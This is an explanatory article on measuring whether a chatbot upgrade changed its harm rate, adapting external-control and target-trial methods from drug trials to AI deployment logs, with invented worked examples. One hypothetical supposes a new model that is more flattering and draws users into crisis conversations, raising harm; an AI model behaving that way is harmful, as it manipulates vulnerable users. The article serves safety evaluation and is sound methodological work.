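# Estimating a Deployed AI System's Harm Rate by Reweighting Historical Logs

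## Estimating a harm rate when no control group was randomised

A harm rate is the number of defined harmful events in a system's use, divided by the amount of that use. Companies that deploy AI systems to the public compute it from a deployment log, the stored record of real use, and monitor it when one model replaces another. Suppose a chatbot developer moves all its users from model A to model B on a single day. Conversations containing a defined harm rise from 2.9 per 10,000 in the month before the switch to 4.0 per 10,000 in the month after. The company or a regulator then has to determine whether model B caused the increase.

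Comparing the two rates directly isn't enough, because the chatbot's users and their requests may have changed in the same month. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they test a treatment without a control group of their own. One of their methods also applies here, which is to weight A's log so that its recorded traffic resembles B's before comparing the rates.

### Rates, denominators and logs

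A harm rate is hard to interpret without a stated denominator, such as conversations or users for a chatbot, examinations for a diagnostic system, or miles for a driverless car. The choice can change which system appears safer. If each user holds twice as many conversations with system B as with system A, and B's harm rate per conversation is a quarter lower, B's harm rate per user is still 50% higher. An engineer who wants to know whether a typical conversation has become safer needs the rate per conversation, while an official concerned with how many people are harmed needs the rate per user.

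A typical log entry contains the user's input, the system's output, the model version, the time and some data about the session or account. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots), adds conversation history and retrieved documents to the context that an analyst may have. Logs therefore contain a lot of information about what people typed but much less about who they were and why they asked, and they usually stop when the user closes the window. A grader, which can be a person or another model, has to read an entry and decide whether it is harmful, because the log doesn't record this.

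### What model A would have done

To tell whether B caused the rise, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened if A had answered the same conversations. Statisticians do this by giving each conversation two potential outcomes. Y(B) is 1 if harm occurs when B answers and 0 if not, and Y(A) is defined the same way for A. The effect of the switch on that conversation is Y(B) − Y(A). We can't observe both outcomes, because only one model answered.

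Averages are more tractable. The quantity of interest is the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over the conversations in B's log, or the effect on the new system's traffic. B's log supplies half of it directly. The other half, the harm rate A would have had on that same traffic, has to come from somewhere else, and A's rate last month is a poor substitute if the traffic has changed. Here is an invented breakdown of the two months, with harms per 10,000 conversations:

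| Kind of conversation | Share of A's log | Rate under A | Share of B's log | Rate under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 1 | 80% | 1 |
| Health or personal crisis | 10% | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| All | 100% | 2.9 | 100% | 4.0 |

B does as well as A on ordinary conversations and better on difficult ones. The overall harm rate rose by 1.1 per 10,000 because the share of difficult conversations doubled. On B's mix of traffic, A's rate would have been 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 per 10,000, so on these figures switching to B lowered the rate by 0.8 per 10,000 with the same traffic.

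The kind of conversation is a confounder here, meaning that it differs between the compared groups and also affects the outcome. Frauen and colleagues give an example from routing, the practice of sending each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged results can make the larger model look worse just because its queries were harder. In an all-at-once switch, everybody gets A before the switch date and B after it, so anything else that changed around then could be a confounder, such as a school holiday, a launch in a new country, or a trick for getting past the safeguards that spread on social media that week.

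If the developer had instead assigned each user to a model at random, both models would have received the same traffic in the same weeks, and the two groups would have differed only by chance in everything except the model, including whatever the log does not record. Chance can still leave two groups unequal, but it does not systematically favour B. In its draft guidance for drug makers, *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says random assignment is the best way to make groups of patients alike in the other influences on the outcome, such as a disease that improves by itself or a biased observer. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) adds that random assignment lets researchers estimate an effect with "minimal reliance on modeling assumptions".

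Random assignment is often missing, for several reasons. Sometimes the developer has already retired A and released its hardware. Sometimes it moved every user to B because nobody planned a comparison. If the company built B to fix a dangerous behaviour, keeping some users on A as a control group would knowingly expose them to that risk. An outside analyst cannot assign users to either system.

Medical researchers have similar reasons for not randomising a control group. Zhu and colleagues list recruitment problems in rare diseases, ethical objections to placebos, cost and long follow-up. AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for oncology trials*, a report on a 2026 workshop, adds that patients may decline to join a trial in which they might get the placebo. The developer of a chatbot with millions of users has a weaker case, because it has no shortage of participants,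 whereas a trial in a rare disease may have twenty patients in all. A company that could have kept one user in a hundred on A for a month, without serious risk to them, should expect to be asked why it didn't.

### Controls from outside the trial

An external control is a comparison group from outside the study. The FDA distinguishes between historical controls, which come from an earlier time, and concurrent controls, which are observed over the same period in another setting. A's log is a historical control for B.

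In a single-arm trial, every patient gets the new treatment, so the comparison depends entirely on external controls. In a hybrid trial, researchers randomise some patients to the old treatment and add external controls to increase the sample size. Zhu and colleagues consider hybrid trials generally less prone to bias, because the randomised part gives a valid, if imprecise, estimate on its own and its controls can reveal problems with the external group. A complete switch from A to B corresponds to a single-arm trial, so it has no randomised controls to provide this check.

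In 1976, the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions for an acceptable historical control, which are still the best-known test of one. Harton, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting*, assessed how well electronic health records could meet them. The table summarises their verdicts and applies the same conditions to model A's log.

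| Pocock's condition | Health records | Model A's log |
|---|---|---|
| A precisely defined standard treatment, the same as the randomised controls received | The main treatment can match; supportive care and setting may differ | The model version is on file, but the instructions and filters around it may have changed |
| A recent clinical study with the same entry requirements | Not a trial at all; some entry rules may be hard to apply | Same product, though sign-up rules, age limits or countries may differ |
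| The same methods of evaluation | Doubtful: records may capture as few as 30% of deaths, or as many as 90% | Within reach if one grader judges both logs |
| Comparable distributions of important patient characteristics | Possible, but unlikely to be exact | What weighting tries to bring about |
| The same organisation and largely the same investigators | Impossible by definition | Easy for the developer, harder for an outsider who combines sources |
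| No other reason to expect different results | Unlikely to hold completely; records from the same period help | Doubtful, since after a complete switch A's log is always the older one |

A developer's log meets Pocock's conditions fairly well, and meets some of them better than hospital records do. But Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, point out that Pocock meant his conditions for combining historical controls with randomised ones. A total rollout has no randomised controls, so even if the log met every condition, the developer would not be in the situation Pocock had in mind. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, say that historical data rarely meet the conditions exactly, and they prefer asking a set of questions about how two studies differ to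 marking each condition as a pass or fail.

FDA is generally sceptical of external controls. It wrote in the 2023 draft that in many situations the likelihood of credibly demonstrating that a drug works with an external control is "low", and that the company should choose a more suitable design. It expects the results to be more convincing when the effect is large. It advises against using external controls to support non-inferiority claims, which state that a new treatment is not appreciably worse than an old one. It also warns that differences between time periods are "difficult to address using statistical analyses alone".

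The agency has not finalised that guidance. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), itself a draft from June, still refers to it as a draft, and no final version appears among FDA's *newly added guidance documents* up to 20 October 2026. In the June draft, FDA repeats that externally controlled trials often have "a high potential for bias". It says they can be persuasive when the disease has a well-defined natural course, the patients and their additional treatments are very similar in both groups, the outcome is objective and measured the same way in both, observation starts at a comparable point, and the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

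Jahanshahi and colleagues found 45 approvals between 2000 and 2019 for which the FDA had accepted external controls, in a selection of fields that left out cancer. Thirty-six were for rare diseases, and 39 used an objective main outcome. One was Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy. 90% of the treated children were alive without ventilation, compared with 25% in the records of 23 untreated patients. It is hard to think of a flaw in the records that would produce such a large gap. The FDA can refuse external controls when the evidence is less dramatic. According to AgencyIQ, uniQure announced in March 2026 that the FDA wanted a randomised trial of the company's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, because an early trial with an external control had not provided enough evidence that the therapy worked. UniQure said this reversed an earlier agreement.

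Harm rates for chatbots mostly fail these tests. Harmful events are rare, successive models may differ only modestly, and a grader's verdict on a conversation is much less objective than a record of death. Worse, developers most want to claim that B is no more harmful than A, which is a non-inferiority claim, so a bias that hides a real increase in harm would give them the result they want.

Not every decision about a model needs evidence as strong as drug approval requires. A company can sensibly rely on weaker evidence when deciding whether to investigate B further or to put A back into use for a week.

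### Covariate shift and outcome drift

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways an external control can mislead. Covariate shift is a systematic difference in recorded covariates, the variables known before treatment starts. For a chatbot, these might be the topic of the first message, the user's past activity or the country. Outcome drift is the difference in outcomes that remains between the external control group and the one the trial had or would have had, after the covariates match. For model A, it is the difference between how A did then and how A would do now on conversations that look the same in the log.

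The doubling of difficult conversations in the example was covariate shift, and weighting deals with it: give A's difficult conversations more weight and its rate comes out at 4.8. Now add some drift. Suppose the developer also replaced its grader in the month of the switch, and the new one is more lenient about health advice. Judged by the new grader, A would have scored 12 on difficult conversations instead of 20, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2 on B's traffic as a whole. B scored 4.0. So B is in fact the more harmful model, by 0.8 per 10,000, while the weighted comparison makes it the safer one by the same amount. The raw difference of 1.1 splits into three pieces:

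(4.0 − 2.9) = (4.8 − 2.9) + (3.2 − 4.8) + (4.0 − 3.2)

1.1 = 1.9 (covariate shift) − 1.6 (outcome drift) + 0.8 (effect of the switch)

Weighting removes the 1.9 but leaves the drift and the effect added together. No analyst can separate them from the recorded outcomes alone, because A answered nothing in the second month. Ten times as many conversations would only give a more precise estimate of their sum.

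The developer can correct for drift caused by a changed grader by having one grader judge both logs. Other kinds of drift are harder to correct. Hatswell and colleagues describe how supportive care improves over the years, so that patients do better on an unchanged drug, and how pathogens evolve resistance, so that patients do worse. Both plausibly have counterparts in a chatbot's traffic, since the filters around a model improve and the people who try to get past them learn from each other.

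The way covariates are measured can also drift. FDA gives the example of a genetic disorder that doctors used to diagnose from symptoms and now find earlier with a genetic test. Patients in the historical group die sooner after diagnosis even if the new drug does nothing. Something similar would happen if a developer retrained the classifier that labels conversations by topic, and "crisis" began to include milder cases. More of B's traffic would carry the label, so weighting would count A's older, more severe crisis conversations more heavily, and B would look safer than it is.

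In medicine, historical comparisons seem to err in one direction. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* (Moroz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) compared how control patients in randomised childhood cancer trials did with how the planners had expected them to do. A historical comparison would have used those expectations in place of a control group, and the paper concludes that such comparisons favour the new treatment. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* (Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives possible reasons why historical controls do worse than current ones, including improvements in care over time and stricter entry rules in trials. For AI systems, there is no good reason to expect the error to have a constant direction. Better filters would make the new model look safer and more skilful attackers would make it look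 more harmful, possibly at the same time.

### How much of this anyone has tried on AI systems

The full procedure comes from medicine, and few published studies apply it to language models. Frauen and colleagues find causal methods in general "underrepresented" in LLM development, although developers rely heavily on logs that didn't come from experiments. One exception is routing, where they report that correcting for which queries went to which model can substantially improve the router's choices. They consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove the confounding. A harm-rate comparison also depends on that information being enough.

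Some parts of this method have been used more than the full method. Researchers have compared driverless cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, adjusting the human figures for where the cars drive. Medical statisticians have checked weighted comparisons against randomised trials of the same treatments. Model developers give logged inputs to a new model to see how it would have answered, which is called replay. Some also randomise a share of live traffic, which supplies the missing control group.

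## Specifying the randomised trial the logs are meant to imitate

Before weighting model A's log, an analyst has to decide which conversations, which versions of the two systems, which harms and what time period the comparison will cover. Epidemiologists make these decisions by writing the protocol of the randomised trial they would have run if they could, then looking in their records for the nearest match to each part of it. Hernán and Robins (2016) set out this procedure in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* and call the imagined experiment the target trial. If the imitation works, the estimate from the records differs from the trial's result only by chance. The European Medicines Agency plans to include the idea in guidance on external controls, due for adoption by mid-2027 (*Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper*, 2026).

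Writing the protocol exposes comparisons that no trial could have made. Hernán and Robins give the example of studies of hormone therapy after menopause that compared women who had been taking hormones for months or years with women who had never taken them. A trial cannot randomly assign women to have already taken hormones for years. These studies did not detect the increase in heart disease risk soon after therapy began, probably in part because the women most vulnerable to it had already dropped out of the hormone group.

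### A protocol for a chatbot upgrade

The table below applies their elements to the switch from A to B. It sets the trial and its imitation side by side, like the reporting checklist in Cashin, Hansford and colleagues' *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*.

| Element | The trial | The imitation in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Conversations that adult account holders start in the consumer app in the four weeks after the switch date | B's log for those weeks; A's log for the four weeks before, under the same rules |
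| Systems compared | A and B, each with a stated system prompt and set of filters | Version records, with a note of every day on which a prompt or filter changed |
| Assignment | A random draw for each user | The calendar: A before the switch, B after it; weighting stands in for the draw |
| Time zero | The user's first message | The timestamp of that message |
| Follow-up | 24 hours | The same; A's window closes 24 hours before the switch, so no conversation meets both models |
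| Outcome | At least one reply that meets a written definition of harm | One grader applies the definition to both logs without seeing the model version |
| Estimand | Difference in harms per 10,000 conversations, on the traffic of those four weeks | The same, with A's rate estimated from its weighted log |
| Analysis plan | Compare the rates, allowing for several conversations by one user | The same, plus weighting on a list of covariates fixed in advance |

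Most rows match fairly well, because one company ran both systems and kept the same kind of record, but assignment does not. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*, a paper on heart patients, says that with an explicit target trial the only unavoidable difference is how people come to get their treatment. That can be true if doctors gave the drug to some patients and withheld it from others over the same years. After an all-at-once switch, the two systems' logs also come from different dates, which adds the risk of drift.

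Upgrading every user at least takes the choice of model away from them, unless the developer leaves A available in a menu. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes how letting users choose can distort a comparison of ratings. A reader who prefers concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its answers more favourably, so the comparison mixes the model's quality with the reader's taste.

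Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects that "emulation" suggests a closer likeness to a randomised trial than records can achieve. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers might think the study was randomised. Both warnings apply even more strongly to a comparison with a historical log.

Eligibility rules may use only what was known when the user sent the first message, and this requirement is easy to break. "Conversations of at least five replies" breaks it because the model influences how long people stay. Routine data cleaning can break it too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave and checked the forecasts against real use. They left out temporary chats, business and staff traffic, users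 who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, and conversations with file attachments. Most of these exclusions depend on facts settled before the first message. But a user may attach a file at the sixth message because the model asked for it, and in a causal comparison, dropping that conversation would mean selecting on something the model did. Of the conversations with attachments, an analyst would do better to exclude only those that open with one and find a way to grade the rest.

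### What counts as model B

"The effect of B" has a clear meaning only if B is a single version of the system. Zhu and colleagues list this as an assumption, requiring a well-defined treatment without multiple versions. Chatbots routinely violate it, because developers replace the model snapshot, edit the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or tighten a filter while keeping the same name in the menu. Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehaviour rates varied during one model's deployment with how much they varied from one deployment to the next. At the median across categories, rates varied more within a deployment. They caution that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound this comparison, so some of the apparent variation in a single model may have come from several successive systems.

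The simplest solution is to define the treatment as the whole package, so the trial compares B with its prompt and filters to A with its own. This suits a regulator, because the public never uses the model without its prompt and filters. But if the model and a new filter arrived on the same day, an engineer can't tell from this comparison which one caused a change. If the filter changed two weeks before the switch, the analyst can keep only A's last two weeks of logs. That halves the control group, but both systems then have the same filter.

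### Turns, conversations and users

Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. This unit suits their purpose of predicting a model's next reply in a given context, but it is less suitable for comparing two logs, because the model affects the number of replies. Suppose A and B each produce 4 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, but A's conversations run to four replies and B's to eight. A's rate is then 1 per 10,000 replies and B's is 0.5, so B looks twice as safe only because its conversations are longer.

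Rates per conversation have a milder version of this problem. If B is more engaging, people will start conversations they would never have started with A, and those conversations have no Y(A) to estimate. A count of harms per user over 28 days avoids this if the analyst fixes the list of users at the switch date, but it doesn't measure the danger of a typical conversation. The protocol above uses the conversation as its unit, so its results should be reported with the number of conversations per user under each model.

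One user's conversations aren't independent. Somebody who has found a way past the filters may produce dozens of harmful conversations in a week, and an analysis that treats them as separate draws will look more precise than it is. By a standard approximation, this correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same user. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so a million conversations carry about as much information as 513,000 independent ones. The formula assumes that everyone is equally active, and very heavy users increase the variance further. A common remedy is to compute the confidence interval by resampling whole users, each with all their conversations from both logs.

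### Time zero and the first message

In a trial, a participant meets the entry rules, receives an assignment and comes under observation at the same moment, called time zero. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) describes four ways in which studies go wrong by separating these events. In the classic case, researchers count patients as aspirin users only if they later fill three prescriptions. If that takes a year, nobody in the aspirin group can have died during the first year, and aspirin will seem to save lives even if it does nothing.

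A developer would make a similar mistake by defining B's users as people who held at least ten conversations with it, because that would exclude anyone who left after a harmful answer in the second conversation. Skipping the first days after a launch can have the same effect. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from day 7 to day 21 after release, which is reasonable for checking a forecast. In a comparison of users, that window would omit everyone who left in the first week, including those who left because of something B wrote.

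For a conversation, time zero should be the user's first message, because every later message is partly a reaction to the model. Adjusting for later messages can hide the harm the analyst is looking for. Suppose the first messages are alike in both months, but B is more flattering than A and draws more people into discussing a personal crisis. By the third message, 20% of B's conversations have reached that subject, compared with 10% of A's. Both models cause 20 harms per 10,000 crisis conversations and 1 per 10,000 others.

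A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

B: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8

The switch caused the whole increase of 1.9 per 10,000. An analyst who weights A's log to match B's on the subject of the third message will double the share of crisis conversations in A's log, get 4.8 for A as well, and conclude that the models are equally safe. The same weights gave the right answer in the earlier example, where more people arrived in a crisis. Only the timing of the variable distinguishes the two cases. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude variables on the path from treatment to outcome.

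Selecting conversations by a later event causes a different problem. If A refuses risky requests bluntly and most users give up, the risky conversations that reach the tenth message under A come from unusually persistent users, while those that reach it under B come from a wider range of users. The two groups then differ even if all the first messages were the same.

Both difficulties affect comparisons of single replies. The context of a fifth reply contains four earlier replies by the same model, so matching on the context removes the effect of those four replies, while ignoring the context means comparing replies given in different situations. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their method for estimating a model's performance to single-round generation. They say that in longer, adaptive exchanges, the user's unrecorded state generally remains connected to the model's output even after accounting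 for the recorded context.

Many first messages contain little information ("can I ask you something?"). The analyst can add the user's earlier activity, but for B's log this must include only activity before the switch date. In B's third week, a user's "activity over the past month" already includes two weeks with B. For A's log, the matching cut-off is the start of its own four-week window.

### Users who already know the old system

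Almost everyone who uses B in its first month has used A before. They have learned what A refuses and how to phrase a request, and the product may have stored notes from those conversations. Hernán and colleagues say that existing users belong in the comparison if the target trial is about switching. For a chatbot, one trial would have existing users of A either switch to B or stay with A, and another would have people opening an account start with either A or B. Hernán and colleagues recommend imitating both kinds of trial where possible, because the effects may differ.

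A trick that defeated system A's safeguards may fail on system B until users find a new one. B would then look safer in its first month than in its sixth. New users have not learned any tricks on A, but there may be few of them, and a marketing campaign can change who signs up from one month to the next.

If someone posts a prompt that gets past B's safeguards, the harm rate also rises among people who would never have discovered it themselves. This violates another of Zhu and colleagues' assumptions, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. They give infectious disease as an example of where it can fail. The protocol should therefore state whether it estimates the effect of moving one user to B or of moving everybody. Logs from a complete switch provide evidence about the effect of moving everybody, while a trial that gave B to 1% of users might miss most of the spread.

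### Whose traffic

Zhu and colleagues report that single-arm trials with external controls often estimate the effect on the treated, because the trial's own patients define the population of interest. For a chatbot, this is the effect on the new system's traffic. Estimating it also requires less overlap between the logs, because A's log must contain cases comparable to everything in B's, but not vice versa. If B is no longer offered in some country, the estimate excludes A's conversations from there.

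If the target is the old traffic, the analyst instead reweights B's log to match A's mix. In the first example, B caused 1 harm per 10,000 ordinary conversations and 16 per 10,000 difficult ones, so its harm rate on A's mix would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5 per 10,000, against A's 2.9. B's advantage shrinks from 0.8 per 10,000 on its own traffic to 0.4 on A's. The difference can even change sign. If B's rates had been 1.5 and 17, switching from A to B would have lowered the harm rate by 0.2 per 10,000 on B's traffic but raised it by 0.15 on A's.

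Judging how the release affected the people it reached requires B's traffic. A's traffic is closer to what the company knew when it decided to switch, and to what a business customer can expect if its users resemble A's users. For the same reason, Jin and Syrgkanis define a model's overall value relative to a stated population, and their result does not cover reweighting to any other population.

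The choice is harder if B's release caused the change in traffic. Williams and colleagues note that recent traffic may not match what a more capable model receives. If people bring B riskier tasks because it can do them, part of the change in mix is a consequence of the release. The effect on B's traffic holds the mix fixed, so it omits this consequence. A company could therefore truthfully report a lower harm rate on comparable conversations even though the release increased the total number of people harmed.

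### Fixing the plan before seeing the results

In its 2023 draft, the FDA tells companies to finish the protocol before the trial begins, including the choice of external control and the analysis, and not to look for a control group once a single-arm trial is over. Companies should make design decisions without seeing the controls' outcomes, except for feasibility checks such as how much data is missing. They should also list every data source they considered and say why they used or rejected it. The draft guideline from the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2025), similarly requires a company that picks its control after the trial to show that it didn't choose a dataset with particularly poor results.

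A chatbot developer has almost certainly seen the controls' outcomes, because it has monitored A's harm rate for months and knows which weeks were bad. Harm rates can vary so much within a deployment that choosing a bad month for A could make an unremarkable successor look like an improvement. A rule for selecting the comparison period, such as "the last four weeks", removes that choice if it is written before the switch. The plan should also fix the harm definitions, the covariates and the unit of analysis.

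Williams and colleagues' forecasting study shows how useful such a record can be. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, along with the harm categories, the measurement window and the statistical tests. They later improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors. One was a rate for the previous model entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Their main hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous model. Correcting the errors raised its p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. A second hypothesis still had a p-value below 0.05, but they write that this result should not count as confirmatory.

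### When the claim is "no worse than before"

The FDA prefers large effects and warns that an external control may be unsuitable when the expected effect is modest. That warning applies to many chatbot upgrades. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in the rate of disallowed content, covering nine categories over three upgrades, and 19 of them were by less than a factor of two. These are raw rates, so they include changes in traffic. The largest change was in extremist content, which rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but rates that low are based on very few cases.

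FDA advises against non-inferiority claims in a footnote that doesn't explain why, but the difficulty isn't hard to reconstruct. The company chooses a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept, and succeeds if the upper end of the confidence interval for B minus A falls below it. Careless measurement usually blurs a real difference, which hurts a company trying to show that B is better but helps one trying to show that B isn't much worse. If A's true rate is 4.0 per 10,000, B's is 5.0 and the margin is 0.8, B should fail. But a grader that catches only 60% of the harms in both logs will give rates of 2.4 and 3.0, a difference of 0.6, so B can pass.

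A historical control adds bias that the confidence interval doesn't account for. In the earlier example with a more lenient grader, B was worse than A by 0.8 per 10,000, but the weighted comparison estimated that it was better by 0.8. Suppose the 95% interval around that estimate ran from −1.4 to −0.2 and the margin was 0.5. B would pass even with an allowance for bias of up to 0.7, but the actual bias was 1.6.

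FDA's advice seems too strict when the margin is wide, because taken literally it would rule out every claim of this kind. In the same example, the weighted comparison put B's rate at 4.0/4.8, or 0.83 times A's. Errors would have to distort that ratio by a factor of 2.4 to hide a doubling of harm, whereas the change of grader distorted it by a factor of 1.5. So a log could support the claim that B hasn't doubled the harm rate even though it couldn't support a claim that B is within 10% of A. One way to judge a proposed margin is to compare it with how much A's rate moved from month to month. If the rate moved by 30% while the model stayed the same, a 10% margin isn't credible.

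*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), a statistical review of ways to combine trials with other data, treats an imitated trial with no randomised comparison behind it as supporting evidence alongside a real trial or, where no real trial exists, as a hypothesis to confirm. A developer that wants to claim a difference of less than 10% should therefore keep A running long enough to randomise some traffic.

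## Weighting the old logs to match the new system's traffic

The analyst counts some of A's conversations more heavily than others so that A's log has the same mix of recorded covariates as B's. The invented logs below give full counts. A conversation is "sensitive" if its first message concerns health or a personal crisis.

| Kind | A's conversations | A's harms | A's rate per 100,000 | B's conversations | B's harms | B's rate per 100,000 |
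|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 90 | 10 | 175,000 | 14 | 8 |
| Sensitive | 100,000 | 200 | 200 | 75,000 | 120 | 160 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 290 | 29 | 250,000 | 134 | 53.6 |

B looks 1.85 times as harmful as A, although its rate is a fifth lower for both kinds of conversation. Sensitive conversations make up 30% of B's log and only 10% of A's. To correct for this, an analyst would:

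1. Pool the two logs and label each conversation with the log it came from.
2. Estimate e(x), the probability that a conversation with covariates x comes from B's log. This is the propensity score.
3. Leave B's conversations as they are and give each of A's the weight e(x)/(1 − e(x)), which is the odds that such a conversation comes from B's log.
4. Divide A's weighted harms by the sum of A's weights, and compare the result with B's raw rate.

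With a single covariate, the score e is a proportion. B's log supplies 175,000 of the 1,075,000 ordinary conversations, so e = 0.163 and the weight is 0.163/0.837 = 0.194. B's log supplies 75,000 of the 175,000 sensitive conversations, so e = 0.429 and the weight is 0.75.

A's weighted harms: 0.194 × 90 + 0.75 × 200 = 167.5

A's weighted conversations: 0.194 × 900,000 + 0.75 × 100,000 = 250,000

A's weighted rate: 67 per 100,000

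On the same traffic, then, B's harm rate is 53.6/67 = 0.80 times A's. If we treat every harm as an independent rare event, the variance of the logarithm of that ratio is roughly

1/134 + (0.194² × 90 + 0.75² × 200)/167.5² = 0.0075 + 0.0041 = 0.0116

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.99. The weights enter as squares, so a few heavily weighted harms can widen the interval a lot. In this case nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from B's 134 harms, and extending A's log further into the past would hardly help.

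### Why the odds give the right mix

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, introduced the score as the probability that a unit receives the treatment, given its covariates. They also wrote it out with Bayes' rule, and for two logs that form gives

e(x)/(1 − e(x)) = (n_B/n_A) × f_B(x)/f_A(x)

where n_B and n_A are the sizes of the logs, and f_B(x) and f_A(x) are the shares of each log with covariates x. For sensitive conversations this is 0.25 × 0.30/0.10 = 0.75, as before. Multiplying A's share f_A(x) by this weight cancels f_A(x) and leaves f_B(x) times a constant, and the constant disappears when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights. So the analyst can grade a random tenth of A's log to save money. All the weights become ten times larger, and the expected rate is still 67.

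A real log has far more than one covariate, but the score can replace a long list of them with one number. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among units with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. For example, conversations with a score of 0.3 might include tax questions from new users in Brazil and poems for long-standing users in France, but the proportions of the two will be the same in A's log as in B's. They also proved that if adjusting for all the covariates removes the confounding, adjusting for the score alone does too.

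Whether it does remove the confounding is an assumption. Zhu and colleagues write the effect on the treated in a form that, for the two logs, becomes

effect = E[Y | B] − E{ E[Y | A, X] | B }

The inner average is A's harm rate for each kind of conversation, and the outer one averages those rates over B's traffic. The result equals the causal effect only if, as assumed earlier, the systems are well defined and users don't affect one another. Every kind of conversation in B's log must also have a chance of appearing in A's. Finally, there must be no outcome drift, meaning that in B's month A would still have caused 10 harms per 100,000 ordinary conversations and 200 per 100,000 sensitive ones.

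*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes the same assumption when it reweights a language model's test scores to the mix of cases expected in deployment. It assumes that only the mix changes, while the outcomes for each kind of case stay as they were. If the assumption fails, the weighted comparison is still useful as a description. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, compare groups from different years this way, showing how much the groups still differ once their recorded covariates match without attributing the difference to a cause.

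### Estimating the score

Counting works for two categories, but Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that once the covariates take many values, most combinations appear in only one of the groups, so their estimated scores are 0 or 1. They suggest fitting a model instead, such as a logistic regression. Analysts now often convert the text of the first message into numerical inputs and fit boosted decision trees, which can detect interactions that the analyst hasn't specified.

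The score model needs to be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the conversations it scores at 0.3 should come from B's log. Li and colleagues recommend checking this within each tenth of the score's range. If a poorly calibrated model gave sensitive conversations a score of 0.6 instead of 0.43, their weight would be 1.5 instead of 0.75. A's weighted rate would then be 98, and B would seem to have almost halved the harm rate.

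Li and colleagues prefer a rich model of the source to a sparse one, because a simple formula can miss interactions that affect both the source and the outcome. But as the model becomes more predictive, its scores move towards 0 and 1 and the estimates lose precision, so the aim is not to predict the source as accurately as possible. In a complete switch, the date of a conversation identifies its log perfectly, so a model that includes the date will leave no comparable conversations.

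With A and B, the analyst has to leave the date out, contrary to the usual advice, and any drift over time stays in the estimate. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how chatbot users react when a model refuses a request, recommends including calendar time as a precaution against drift. That works for refusals because the same model refuses some requests and answers others on the same day. For A and B, the app's version number should normally be left out too. It predicts which log a record came from almost as well as the date does, and Zhu and colleagues advise against covariates that are related to the treatment but unrelated to the outcome.

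### Other target populations

The odds weight belongs to a family of weights. Li and colleagues show that choosing among them amounts to choosing a population. The table shows four of their weights applied to the example.

| Target population | Weight for A's conversations | Weight for B's conversations | Sensitive share | A's rate | B's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's traffic | e/(1 − e) | 1 | 30% | 67.0 | 53.6 | −13.4 |
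| A's traffic | 1 | (1 − e)/e | 10% | 29.0 | 23.2 | −5.8 |
| Both logs pooled | 1/(1 − e) | 1/e | 14% | 36.6 | 29.3 | −7.3 |
| Overlap | e | 1 − e | 23% | 53.0 | 42.4 | −10.6 |

The ratio is 0.80 in every row only because B's rate is a fifth lower than A's for both kinds of conversation. The difference between the two rates more than doubles from A's traffic to B's.

Weights for the pooled population, which statisticians call inverse-probability weights, make sense when the combined group is one that somebody cares about, such as all the patients in a registry. Two logs rarely form such a group, because the analyst decides how much of each to include. If the analyst included 250,000 of A's conversations instead of a million, the pooled share of sensitive conversations would rise from 14% to 20% and A's weighted rate would rise from 36.6 to 48, even though neither model's behavior had changed.

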